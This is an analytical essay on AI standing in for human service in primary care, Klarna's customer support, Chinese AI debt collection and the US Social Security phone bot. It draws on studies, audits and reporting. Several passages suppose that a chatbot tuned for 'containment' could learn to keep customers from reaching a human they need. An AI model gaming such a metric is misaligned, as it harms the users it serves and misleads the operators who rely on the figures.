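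Whether AI replaced a human doctor depends on how Mass General Brigham would otherwise have spent the money for Care Connect. It had pledged $400 million over five years for primary care, including the Care Connect contract, but would not tell KFF Health News what the contract cost. Michael Barnett, one of its doctors, told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that the spending is "undermining our capacity" to build primary care that can serve more patients. Helen Ireland, the doctor who manages the programme, replies that it isn't replacing in-person care, which most patients still have. If higher pay would have kept enough doctors from leaving, some Care Connect patients would still have a doctor. But hiring more doctors would have taken time, and MacDonald needed her prescription that month.

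The evidence on quality is limited. In a small study funded by K Health, researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, compared several hundred recommendations by K Health's AI and by doctors. The AI was slightly better at spotting critical warning signs, and the doctors were better at changing their plans as they learned more from the patient. Steven Lin, Stanford's chief of primary care, thinks these tools are safest for immediate problems such as rashes and urinary infections, but Mass General Brigham also uses Care Connect for diabetes and depression.

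Ireland says doctors still make every decision about care. That matches most of MacDonald's experience, but when she tried to book an appointment for travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot before going to the clinic. Another patient, Rocco Giuliano, got his prescriptions from a doctor and told CBS News that he "didn't even know AI was involved".

An uninsured person who asks ChatGPT about the same symptoms also starts with a chatbot, but no doctor receives a summary. The advantage of insurance here is having a doctor involved after the chatbot, not avoiding AI.

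### When a reassured patient stays at home

Suppose a woman with asthma uses her inhaler four times without relief, and a chatbot advises her to see a doctor tomorrow. If the chatbot was Care Connect and she later went to one of Mass General Brigham's hospitals, staff could find the earlier contact, because Mass General Brigham promises in *24/7 Virtual Primary Care* that a patient's records stay connected across its system. If it was ChatGPT, the emergency doctor would know only that she had come in late, and OpenAI would have the conversation but no record of what happened to her.

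To look for mistakes, OpenAI has had doctors review more than 700,000 example answers, and it uses software to scan real conversations for possible factual errors, which the company says fell by 71 per cent in two months. Both methods examine only the messages, so they can miss symptoms the user left out. For example, advice to take aspirin and rest is reasonable for most headaches, and a reviewer might see nothing wrong with it if the user never mentioned how suddenly the pain began.

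Users' opinions are not much help either. In KFF's first poll, 92 per cent of those who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but a patient who had been falsely reassured would probably be satisfied too, at least until the symptoms got worse.

Unnecessary advice to see a doctor is easier for patients to discover than false reassurance, because the doctor tells them that nothing is wrong. If companies learned mainly from complaints about false alarms, they might make their chatbots too reassuring. So far the opposite seems to be happening, at least for mental health, where Weilnhammer and colleagues found that every chatbot they tested leaned towards recommending more urgent care. Bean and colleagues suggest that developers may have an incentive to be cautious.

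Researchers, not patients, revealed the asthma failure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged ChatGPT Health in its public monitor of AI incidents based on the published test, not on a report from anyone who had been harmed (*Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*, 2026).

Studies of real patients are rare. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for research up to November 2025 and found only four studies that met their criteria. All four tested older software that follows fixed rules, and under-triage rates were between 2 and 17 per cent. None reported a serious injury, but they didn't assess whether patients came to harm. One recorded patients' race and type of insurance but didn't compare how safe the advice was for different groups.

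Cheng (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that examined the care people intended to get and the care they actually got after using an AI symptom checker. The study found that their use of health services became more appropriate. Appropriate use is a better measure than satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether people recovered.

Nobody knows whether poorer patients are less likely to discover a chatbot's mistake. KFF reports follow-up with a doctor by age, but not by income or insurance. Its figures imply that nearly six in ten adults under 30 who asked AI about their physical health did not then see a doctor. People who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor seem especially unlikely to pay one to check the answer.

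Emergency departments could find some of these mistakes by asking patients whether they consulted a chatbot and what it advised, but they would miss anyone who never came in. To find those people, researchers would need users' permission to link their conversations to later hospital and death records.

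## Klarna and human customer service as a paid extra

Mass General Brigham had patients use an AI agent before seeing a doctor because it couldn't find enough doctors. Customer service staff are quicker to hire and train, so a company that uses a chatbot instead is mostly choosing how much to spend on each customer. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has made that choice unusually publicly. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has described human service both as available to every customer and as something for VIPs.

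### The assistant that did the work of 700 agents

Klarna's OpenAI-powered assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to the February 2024 press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched their customer satisfaction scores. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million.

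These comparisons would make the assistant look better than it is if it mostly got the easy questions. The other third of the chats, about 1.15 million that month, probably included more of the difficult disputes. Klarna also reported 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries and took this as a sign that the assistant resolved problems more accurately. But repeat inquiries would also fall if more customers got wrong answers and gave up.

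Klarna's early assistant does not seem to have kept customers from reaching a human. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support" (quoted in Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

Klarna substituted AI for human service, but it launched the assistant for its customers in general, in 23 countries, rather than aiming it at poorer ones. In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski says no Klarna employee lost a job to the assistant, because the company bought less work from outsourcing firms and did not replace staff who left. It is unclear from this what happened to the outsourced agents.

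### "Always a human" and "a VIP thing"

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised "always a human if you want". As a first step, Klarna had taken on just two freelance agents, who could choose their own hours. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

A few weeks later, at the SXSW festival in London, Siemiatkowski said human customer service was "always going to be a VIP thing". He compared it to hand-stitched clothing, which sells for more than mass-produced clothing. In the same talk he again promised customers "a human connection". ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* took the VIP remark to mean that people might have to pay to speak to a person, but noted that he had not explained how this would work.

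The two statements are compatible if everyone can reach a human eventually and VIPs can reach one sooner, or reach a better agent. On a podcast in February 2026, Siemiatkowski combined them, saying that everyone who wants a human connection should get it and that this is what VIP service will look like. If everyone gets it, "VIP" just means good service, but his clothing comparison only makes sense if most people don't get it.

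Klarna reversed course less than the headlines suggested. Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (GPA, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025). So its workload grew by about a fifth in the year that Klarna was supposedly returning to human agents.

Klarna has also recruited some of its most enthusiastic customers to answer questions part-time from home. Siemiatkowski says satisfaction with them is "through the roof", but Mitchell reports no figures. In Mukherjee (2026), *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*, he said a growing share of Klarna's staff will support customers. However, he expects the workforce to shrink from more than 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, so the number of staff supporting customers may not grow.

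### What a customer can buy today

In August 2026, Klarna announced four paid memberships for 11 European countries, at €4.99, €9.99, €19.99 and €44.99 a month. The €19.99 membership, Premium, includes "access to a dedicated support team", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Launches New Membership Tiers With Fee Cuts and Higher Cash-Back Rewards*. The announcement does not specify that the team is human, though Klarna probably wouldn't advertise it otherwise. Premium also includes up to 12 digital subscriptions, travel benefits and a metal card, so the support may matter little to many members.

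Few Klarna customers pay for membership. Klarna had just over a million members across all its plans in October 2025, when Premium cost €17.99. In August 2026, Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million users. Unless membership has grown very quickly, only 1 or 2 per cent of users are members, and fewer still have the dedicated team.

Customers who don't pay for membership can still reach a person, at least in the United States. According to Elliott Advocacy, a consumer help organisation, most people who contact Klarna there start with the AI assistant, but they can also call a phone line or get from the assistant to a human agent. The paid tier therefore seems to offer a better route to support, but Klarna doesn't publish waiting times or results for members and non-members, so it is unknown how much better.

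Those figures would help show Klarna's motive. A longer queue for people who don't pay could simply be a way to save money. Hiding the phone number, or offering a transfer only after three failed attempts with the chatbot, would look more like making the free service worse to get people to pay, as with Dupuit's missing roof, especially if agents were free to take the call. There is no evidence that Klarna does either.

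Klarna also does not reserve its AI for the customers it values least. Early access to AI can be a privilege when the AI does something customers want. In November 2026, Klarna opened a new assistant for shopping, returns and bookings to a small first group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

### Why a company would keep people for its best customers

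*Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with airline and bank customers. Customers with gold or platinum status reacted worse to a chatbot than basic customers did, even when it delivered the same outcome as a human. This was partly because they felt the chatbot overlooked their individual needs and partly because they felt entitled to a person.

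Customers who had earned their status through effort or payment disliked the chatbot more than those who had received it by luck, for instance in a lottery. Tatavarthy and colleagues advise companies to give customers who have earned their status priority for human service. Including three supplementary studies, the research had more than 4,000 participants, all customers in the US, according to Kragh (2025) in *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like “just another customer”*.

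Basic customers also preferred humans to chatbots, but by a smaller margin than platinum customers did. The experiments did not show that platinum customers would leave if they were served by a chatbot.

A company could reserve humans for its best customers even if everyone disliked chatbots equally, because some customers are worth more. Klarna's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.042 billion, or about $35 a year per user. A Premium member pays about $277 a year in fees. To take an invented figure, say that a human answer costs $5 more than an automated one and that each customer needs help once a year. Losing an ordinary user costs a year's revenue of $35, so the chatbot saves money unless it drives away more than one ordinary user in seven. For Premium members, it stops saving money once it drives away one in 55. (The real gap is smaller, since Klarna has to pay for the members'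 perks.)

Companies can also placate important customers more cheaply by changing how they describe the chatbot. Martuza told Kragh that calling it "premium", "personalized" or "highly rated" reduced the negative reaction by up to a third. Because the label did not improve the answers, this is a reason to be careful about using satisfaction scores, including Klarna's, as evidence that a customer got the right answer.

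### Do companies sort callers by value?

There is little direct evidence that companies reserve human customer service for people who pay more. Some debt collectors assign AI by the size of the debt, but for shops, banks and airlines, most of the public evidence is advertised perks and statements of intent. Several hotels and airlines list round-the-clock human support among the benefits of their top tiers, according to Kragh. In late 2022, the Forrester analyst Bernhard Schaffrik told ITPro that a company could offer "only" chatbots to buyers of a cheap product and a human to people who pay a premium, but he warned that this might damage the company's reputation.

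When a company advertises human service as a perk, customers without it at least know what they are missing. A company could also secretly sort callers by how much they spend, and those at the back of the queue would think the line was busy. Researchers could test for this by opening accounts at different tiers, asking each company the same questions and recording how long it took to reach a person. No one appears to have published such a test of Klarna or its competitors.

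In a survey by Quantum Metric, which sells digital analytics, 40 per cent of British respondents said they were willing to pay a monthly fee for human service, according to ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’*. Their answers didn't commit them to paying, and the result doesn't show whether the rest were happy with a chatbot or couldn't afford the fee. More than half of the respondents felt that only a real person properly resolved their complaints.

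Hirschman's argument implies that separate service for Premium members could also make Klarna's chatbot worse for everyone else, because the company would hear less from those members about the chatbot's faults.

The metric managers choose can add to the problem. Mitchell warns that companies often pursue "containment", the share of contacts that never reach a human agent. A chatbot trained or adjusted to raise that share might learn to discourage customers from reaching a human agent even when they need one. Containment would look excellent, although the company never wanted this behaviour. Nobody has shown that Klarna's assistant behaves this way.

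### Customers who would rather have the chatbot

Many people with a simple question would rather get an immediate answer from software than wait ten minutes in a queue. In *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026), the technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic online bank, says that 80 per cent of customer sessions end without a human and that 70 per cent of those get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when humans answered everything.

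The comparison is not quite fair to the human agents, who used to get the hard questions too. A session can also end without a human because the customer gave up, although that customer would be unlikely to give the top rating. The comparison is still reasonable evidence that a good chatbot satisfies most people with routine banking questions, whatever their income.

Part of people's resistance to chatbots is a reluctance to start with a service that may only send them to another one. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) describes experiments on this "gatekeeper aversion". Distrust of algorithms made it stronger. More people chose the chatbot when they knew its average waiting time and what it could and couldn't do, and fewer chose it when the stakes were higher. So a customer may sensibly want a chatbot for a delivery date and a person for a disputed debt.

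Companies can also use AI to help human agents instead of replacing them. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School ran a year-long randomized experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, in which AI suggested replies. With the suggestions, agents answered 22 per cent faster and sent more messages, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Their messages also scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, though a language model did the scoring.

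New agents gained the most. The researchers estimated that a complete beginner would respond about 70 per cent faster, and that the suggestions were worth nearly five months' experience. If companies put their best staff on premium lines and trainees on ordinary ones, this kind of AI could narrow the gap between the two lines.

The suggestions did little for people who kept complaining about the same problem, such as repeated delivery failures, because a kinder message did not fix the deliveries. They improved the mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription by helping agents find out why and offer alternatives. That is good for the company, but a customer who can't afford the subscription might have been better off cancelling.

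The institute concludes that using AI to help human agents works better than automation alone. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared agents with and without AI, but neither group with a chatbot alone. In the experiment, customers whom a chatbot had just failed to help suspected they were still talking to a machine when the human agent replied too quickly, and slower replies improved their mood.

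### Laws that guarantee a human

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 business and individual customers in February and March 2026. It found that 87 per cent thought it essential for companies using generative AI to offer a human agent, and half said such AI made it easier to get help. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds, so guaranteeing that option might lead more people to try the chatbot.

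A US bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, to transfer them to a human in the United States. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

EU customers already have a limited right to deal with a person when they buy financial services at a distance, under a directive that took effect in June 2026. If a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a product, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract, but afterwards only in justified cases. The European Commission had planned to propose a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, in late 2026.

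Spain has gone further with a customer service law, passed in December 2025, that covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy and water. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and callers can ask for a person. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply. They must answer 95 per cent of requests for a person within three minutes on average. Without a time limit, a company could give everyone the right to speak to a person, leave most of them on hold for an hour and sell a shorter wait as a premium service.

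## AI debt collectors assigned by the size of the debt

Companies seldom publish the rules that decide which customers deal with a machine. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe one such rule, used by a large Chinese company that lends to online shoppers. If a borrower had fallen behind before and had 300 yuan (about $42) or less of the loan left to repay, an AI caller took the case, almost always permanently. Larger debts went to a human by the sixth day. AI also handled any missed payment of 20 yuan or less, while humans called everyone who was late for the first time.

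The lender introduced AI callers in 2018 to handle the number of cases and save on wages. A human call costs about the same whether the borrower owes $20 or $2,000, so human callers are worth their wages mainly on large debts. Nobody was selling these borrowers an upgrade to a human collector, so the lender had no reason to make the AI worse on purpose. The case also fits the idea of AI substitution only loosely, because a debt collector works for the lender, not the borrower.

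A small debt does not prove the borrower is poor. Someone who owes 250 yuan may have bought something cheap or nearly paid off something expensive. The researchers had no data on income, but borrowers who owed 100 to 500 yuan looked only slightly worse off than the company's late payers overall. About 10 per cent of them had a bachelor's degree, compared with 13 per cent of all late payers, and their average credit score was 4.9 out of ten, against 5.4. The rule directed human effort to the largest debts, which did not necessarily mean giving AI to the poor.

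### Debts just above and below 300 yuan

Choi and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off that decides their treatment. A borrower still owing 299 yuan is much like one owing 301, but the first got AI indefinitely and the second soon got a person. Comparing all the AI cases with all the human ones would reveal little about the callers, because people with large debts differ from people with small ones in many ways.

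The researchers fitted one line to the repayments of borrowers with debts below the 300-yuan cut-off and another to the repayments of those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Because the lines allow for repayment rising or falling gradually with the size of the debt, a sudden jump at the cut-off is hard to explain except by the change of caller.

Comparing borrowers on either side of the 300-yuan cut-off would be unreliable if they could choose their side, but the company never disclosed the rule. An unusual number of debts were exactly 300 yuan, but the same was true at 200 and 400, probably because people like round numbers. Leaving out the debts closest to the cut-off barely changed the results. Borrowers on either side had similar ages, education and credit scores. Repayment did not jump at 200 or 400 yuan, where the caller stayed the same.

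After 30 days, AI had collected 73 per cent of the overdue amount and humans 82 per cent. These figures include late fees and count later payments as worth slightly less. After a year the gap was still about 5 percentage points, or less than a dollar on a typical missed payment of 143 yuan. With the callers' pay subtracted, the difference stopped being statistically significant after about eight months, so the rule cost the lender little.

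AI also made some of the early calls on debts just above the cutoff. The paper gives AI's share of these calls as about 80 per cent in one passage and 20 per cent in another, so the comparison is clearer from day six, when humans handled all of those cases.

### Four days of AI, then a human

The second experiment covers larger debts. Each month the company picked a random 10 per cent of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan. AI callers contacted half of them from day two to day five, and humans took over from day six. Human callers handled the other half throughout. The 147,424 cases had an average of about $215 overdue.

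Percentage of the overdue amount collected:

| Days overdue | Small debts: AI | Small debts: mainly humans | Larger debts: AI, then humans | Larger debts: humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| 360 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

By day five, AI collectors were 12 points behind human collectors on the larger debts. Humans closed most of the gap within days of taking over, but a year later, the borrowers who had started with AI had still repaid about 1 per cent less than those who had started with humans.

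Borrowers in the AI group also missed more of their later payments. In that group, 62.7 per cent missed the next payment, compared with 60.4 per cent in the human group, and the gap was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment. Over the year, the monthly gaps add up to roughly one extra missed payment for every five borrowers. Borrowers in both groups missed about six payments each.

Choi and colleagues conclude that AI calls alienate borrowers from the company. To check whether any weak start does the same damage, they looked at borrowers whose first human call came at a weekend or from a new employee. These borrowers paid less at first but caught up within days. This suggests that a weak start alone doesn't explain the damage, though even those calls were far more effective than the AI's.

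The later missed payments may also come partly from repeated rounds of AI calls, not just from the first four days. Under the company's rules, borrowers who started with AI in this experiment generally got AI first again whenever they fell behind on another payment. Most of them missed the next one, so many went through several rounds. Repetition doesn't so easily explain the 1 per cent still missing from the original payment, which humans were chasing from day six.

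### Promises to a machine

Both kinds of caller tried to get the borrower to promise to pay. Earlier experiments have found that people dislike breaking promises. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, because they don't feel they owe it anything and mind less if it catches them misbehaving.

In the first call each borrower answered on day two, 44 per cent of those called by the AI promised to pay, compared with 65 per cent of those called by a human. Of those who promised, 34 per cent paid the same day after AI calls and 54 per cent after human calls. Among borrowers who made no promise, the gap was much smaller, with 22 per cent paying the same day after AI calls and 28 per cent after human calls.

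Borrowers chose whether to promise, so the people who promised an AI may have differed from those who promised a human. The promises also differed, because the AI counted only promises to pay that day, while a human could also count a promise to pay by the end of the next day. This difference should have made promises to the AI look more reliable on the first day, which strengthens the researchers' case.

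But the AI was also worse at conversation. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, against 47 for humans, and it sorted whatever the borrower said into seven prepared categories. Humans also called more often, but that explains only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on day two. The experiment can't separate the effect of borrowers feeling less obligation to an AI from the effect of its poorer conversation.

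### Better for whom?

All these results measure quality by how much money the lender collects. A borrower would judge a call by whether it got the amount right, kept the debt private and offered a plan they could afford. The two standards agree when someone has forgotten to pay, because a good reminder saves that person late fees, but they conflict when a persuasive caller gets someone who is short of money to pay this bill before the rent.

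A caller that collects less may therefore be gentler, and in some ways the AI was. For small debts, humans phoned two to four times as often as the AI during the first 25 days. On day 15, about a third of the humans' calls went to "emergency contacts", typically the borrower's parents or colleagues, compared with 2 per cent of the AI's.

In other ways the AI was harsher. It kept calling people with small unpaid debts almost twice a day for up to a year, long after human collectors had started calling less. It was scripted to tell people without money that "you can always find a way to raise money", for instance from family or friends. It apologised to someone in hospital and then asked them to pay now. It refused any deadline later than the end of the day, and if the borrower's sister answered, it told her that the bill was "severely overdue".

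Being left alone can also harm borrowers. On the average small payment, a month's delay adds about 7 yuan (roughly a dollar) in interest and late fees. The larger risk comes at 90 days, when the company reports the borrower to credit agencies and stops lending to them. A bad record can also make it hard to book a hotel or a ride without a deposit. By day 90, AI had collected 80 per cent of the overdue amount on small debts and humans 86 per cent, so AI probably left more people with a default on their record for a debt of about $20. The long-run gap between AI and human collectors was widest for borrowers with the worst credit scores, who were least able to cope with another default. Choi and colleagues don't report how many borrowers defaulted or how it affected them.

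The lender would notice quickly if its AI collected less, because it ran a permanent experiment to measure this. It was less able to notice harm to borrowers. A complaint about the calls fitted none of the AI's seven categories, so the AI gave its closing words and told the borrower to contact customer service. Someone who refused to pay because the bill was wrong would appear in the repayment figures as another unpaid debt. The AI was following its script, so none of this is an alignment failure.

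### Feeling judged

People may prefer a machine when the subject is embarrassing. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,514 people, mostly in eleven European countries. Each read the script of a phone call about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI collector, then rated it.

The clearest difference was in shame. After allowing for age, sex and country, 19 per cent of those who read the human version would feel judged or stigmatised, compared with 11 per cent for the AI version. The gap was wider among older people. The human collector did slightly better on fairness (90 per cent against 87) and empathy (79 against 75). Trust in the information was about the same for both.

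AI also scored slightly higher for efficiency, but the researchers had written a longer wait into the human script, so that result is weak evidence about AI. Both calls ended well, with an instalment plan, which the Chinese AI had no authority to offer. Participants came from online panels and didn't need any experience of debt, and imagining a collector's call is much less stressful than getting one. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection firm with an interest in finding that people accept AI. Even so, the result on shame fits the Chinese evidence on promises. If people feel less judged by a machine, they may find the call easier to bear but also be more likely to ignore the bill.

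### Newer voices

The Chinese results are now old. The last upgrade in the data came in 2022, every debt entered collection before December of that year, and the AI's voice was obviously synthetic. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier automated collectors could only give information and reminders, and aims to build models that negotiate. But in *Everyone is unique* (2026), which tests models on debtors with different personas, most models still succeeded less than 75 per cent of the time.

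A better AI may not bring in much more money overall. Between the first and fourth versions of the Chinese system, the amount collected by day five rose by 3 points. The human collectors who took over after that had harder cases left and collected less, so the total by day ten had barely changed. The upgrade didn't measurably reduce later missed payments either.

A natural voice could close more of the gap if borrowers were reacting to how the AI sounded, but if they were reacting to knowing it was a machine, the voice would help only while they couldn't tell. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI callers' success rate at selling loan renewals fell by 80 per cent when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. They also suggest that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume every caller is a machine and cooperate less with humans too.

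Newer systems could treat borrowers better in ways that repayment figures don't capture. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a small language model to follow legally regulated calling procedures and tested it on a Thai phone agent. The agent must confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt, which would have kept the borrower's sister from learning of it. But the rules given to such an agent can be faulty. An audit of the project's specification found 11 defects.

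Cheap calls also make it easy to call too much. The South African firm Nutun says its AI collector, Zoey, made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and collected almost 7 million rand, or about 4 rand a call (Cline, 2026, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*). Nutun also says Zoey works on more than 80,000 accounts. If Zoey called about 80,000 accounts that month, each received around 22 calls on average, including unanswered ones.

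In a Dutch field experiment summarised by ABI, more borrowers repaid, with fewer calls, when an algorithm decided whom to call than when human collection officers did.

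## Automated phone lines for Social Security and Medicaid

The Chinese lender ran a permanent experiment to measure how much its AI callers collected. A public benefits agency earns nothing from its calls, and the people who phone it can't switch to another provider. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays about 75 million people, including retired workers, disabled people and bereaved families. In a survey cited in KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, more than a third of recipients said they couldn't afford necessities such as food or housing without the money.

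The SSA uses the same phone line for rich and poor callers, but people with a simple request and a computer can use its website instead. Callers are therefore more likely to have a complicated problem or be unable to get the website to work. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town who needed to change her bank details. The website locked her out, she couldn't reach anyone by phone, and she says the callback she requested never came. The office that could have helped her in person was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. Her payments had stopped, and she needed help from a US senator's office to solve the problem.

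### A phone bot with 74 answers

In April 2025, the SSA put an AI phone bot on its national helpline. The bot asks how it can help and matches what the caller says to one of 74 frequently asked questions. Callers can ask for an employee by saying "agent".

John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments, which the government can later demand back. The bot kept giving him standard answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the bot malfunctioned.

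The SSA developed a bot under the Biden administration but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer at the time, told KFF Health News that her team wanted to clean up the policy information behind the bot's answers first. The Trump administration released it while the agency was losing staff. Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, count roughly 7,500 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, or 13 per cent of the workforce. When a Democrat in Congress raised the low staffing, SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano replied that the agency was "also at an all-time technological high".

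AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the helpline about 25 times in autumn 2025. On some calls the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which is for elderly and disabled people with little money. That confusion is most dangerous for the poorest callers. For example, savings don't reduce a retirement benefit but can end SSI payments, so someone on SSI who was told the retirement rule could save too much and lose their income.

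Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who asked whether the SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The agency's phone bot talked about a railway workers' pension scheme and domestic partnerships instead. It has cut off other clients after wrongly registering their questions as answered. Dama says the bot has improved dramatically since its launch, but that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want.

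### How a two-hour wait counts as zero

Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the waiting times the SSA published and asked its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to check them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General then produced *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit of calls to the national helpline in the fiscal year ending in September 2025.

The SSA's main measure is "average speed of answer", the time callers spend on hold before an employee answers. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, callers can hang up and have the SSA call them back. The SSA counts anyone who accepts the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

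Suppose one caller holds for an hour and three others accept callbacks that each take 1 hour 50 minutes. The average speed of answer is 15 minutes (60 ÷ 4, with callback waits counted as zero), although nobody reaches an employee in less than an hour and the average wait is more than an hour and a half.

The SSA's real figures were very similar. During the year, employees answered 9.3 million callers who had held and called back 23.8 million others. The average speed of answer was about 15 minutes. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, people who held waited an average of 59 minutes, and callbacks took an average of 1 hour 51 minutes. (The audit's own yearly average for callbacks is slightly lower, at 108.6 minutes.)

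A draft of the audit included the "total wait time" for all callers who reached an employee. This figure averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025, but it was deleted after the SSA reviewed the draft, Kornfield and Rein (2026) reported in *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence*. Neither the SSA nor the inspector general answered their questions about it.

The deletion did not hide much, because the missing figure can be estimated from the ones that remained. Callbacks count as zero, so dividing the average speed of answer by the average time on hold gives the share of callers who held. The total is then

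average wait = average speed of answer + (share called back × average callback time).

| Month | Average speed of answer (minutes) | Average time on hold | Average callback time | Estimated average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 | 51 | 109 | 95 |
| January 2025 | 30 | 100 | 152 | 137 |
| September 2025 | 7 | 19 | 62 | 46 |

These estimates are approximate, since some callers held for a while before accepting a callback, but they fit the deleted range well.

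These averages exclude the roughly 25 million calls that ended without any service. Some callers hung up, some didn't answer when the SSA called back, and about 3 million got a message to try later. If the SSA hasn't made a callback by the end of the day, it cancels the callback and counts the call as "abandoned". Taylor's missing callback may have been counted this way.

### The callers missing from the satisfaction survey

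The audit also reports that 87 per cent of callers who answered a post-call survey said the SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact. It confirms that people who dealt only with the automated system could not take the survey. By the SSA's count, that system handled 34.7 million calls, about half of the calls the agency classed as served.

If the automated system resolved half of its calls and employees resolved 87 per cent of theirs, the overall rate would be 68 per cent of the calls classed as served, and about half of all calls once the 25 million unserved ones are included. The automated system could resolve far more than half of its calls, since many callers only want a form or a replacement Medicare card, but the survey can't show whether it does.

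The standard for being "served" by the automated system is also low. The SSA Office of the Inspector General describes callers as abandoning the system if they hung up without giving a response or completing a task, so a caller who asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and gave up would apparently count as served. Dama's clients might also count as served when the bot cut them off.

The SSA has two other ways to learn about such failures. It collects feedback through its website, which is little use to someone who phoned because the website didn't work. It also says it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls. Reviewers would see the answer about railway pensions but, as with OpenAI's checks on health conversations, could miss a fact the caller left out, such as being on SSI.

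The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* credits the new phone system with "improving call containment". This measure could reward a company's chatbot for keeping customers from reaching a human. But the SSA bot's known failures look like ordinary errors and poor design, and there is no evidence that it learned to do this.

### The agency's defence

The inspector general concluded that the SSA's published figures were accurate and that its phone service had improved. The figures are accurate if one accepts the SSA's definitions. Average speed of answer was already an official goal before Bisignano arrived, and waiting for a callback is easier than holding because people can do other things while they wait. But the SSA's press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, said that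 the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. That was wrong even by the SSA's definitions, because 7 minutes was the average speed of answer.

Bisignano told lawmakers that the SSA had stopped emphasising waiting times because they were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. If waiting times do influence whether people call, a published figure that is too low could lead someone to call during a short break at work when they need an hour.

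Waits did get shorter, however. Between January and September 2025, the average time on hold fell by four fifths, and callbacks came more than an hour sooner. January was an unusually bad month because a new law affecting 3.2 million people had set off a surge of calls, but by the estimates above, the total wait also halved between October 2024 and September 2025.

It is harder to credit the bot for this. The national line's staff fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. In July, the SSA began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month. Romig and O'Connor say the reassigned employees got only a few hours' training and that their usual work suffered. The inspector general did not examine the effect on local offices.

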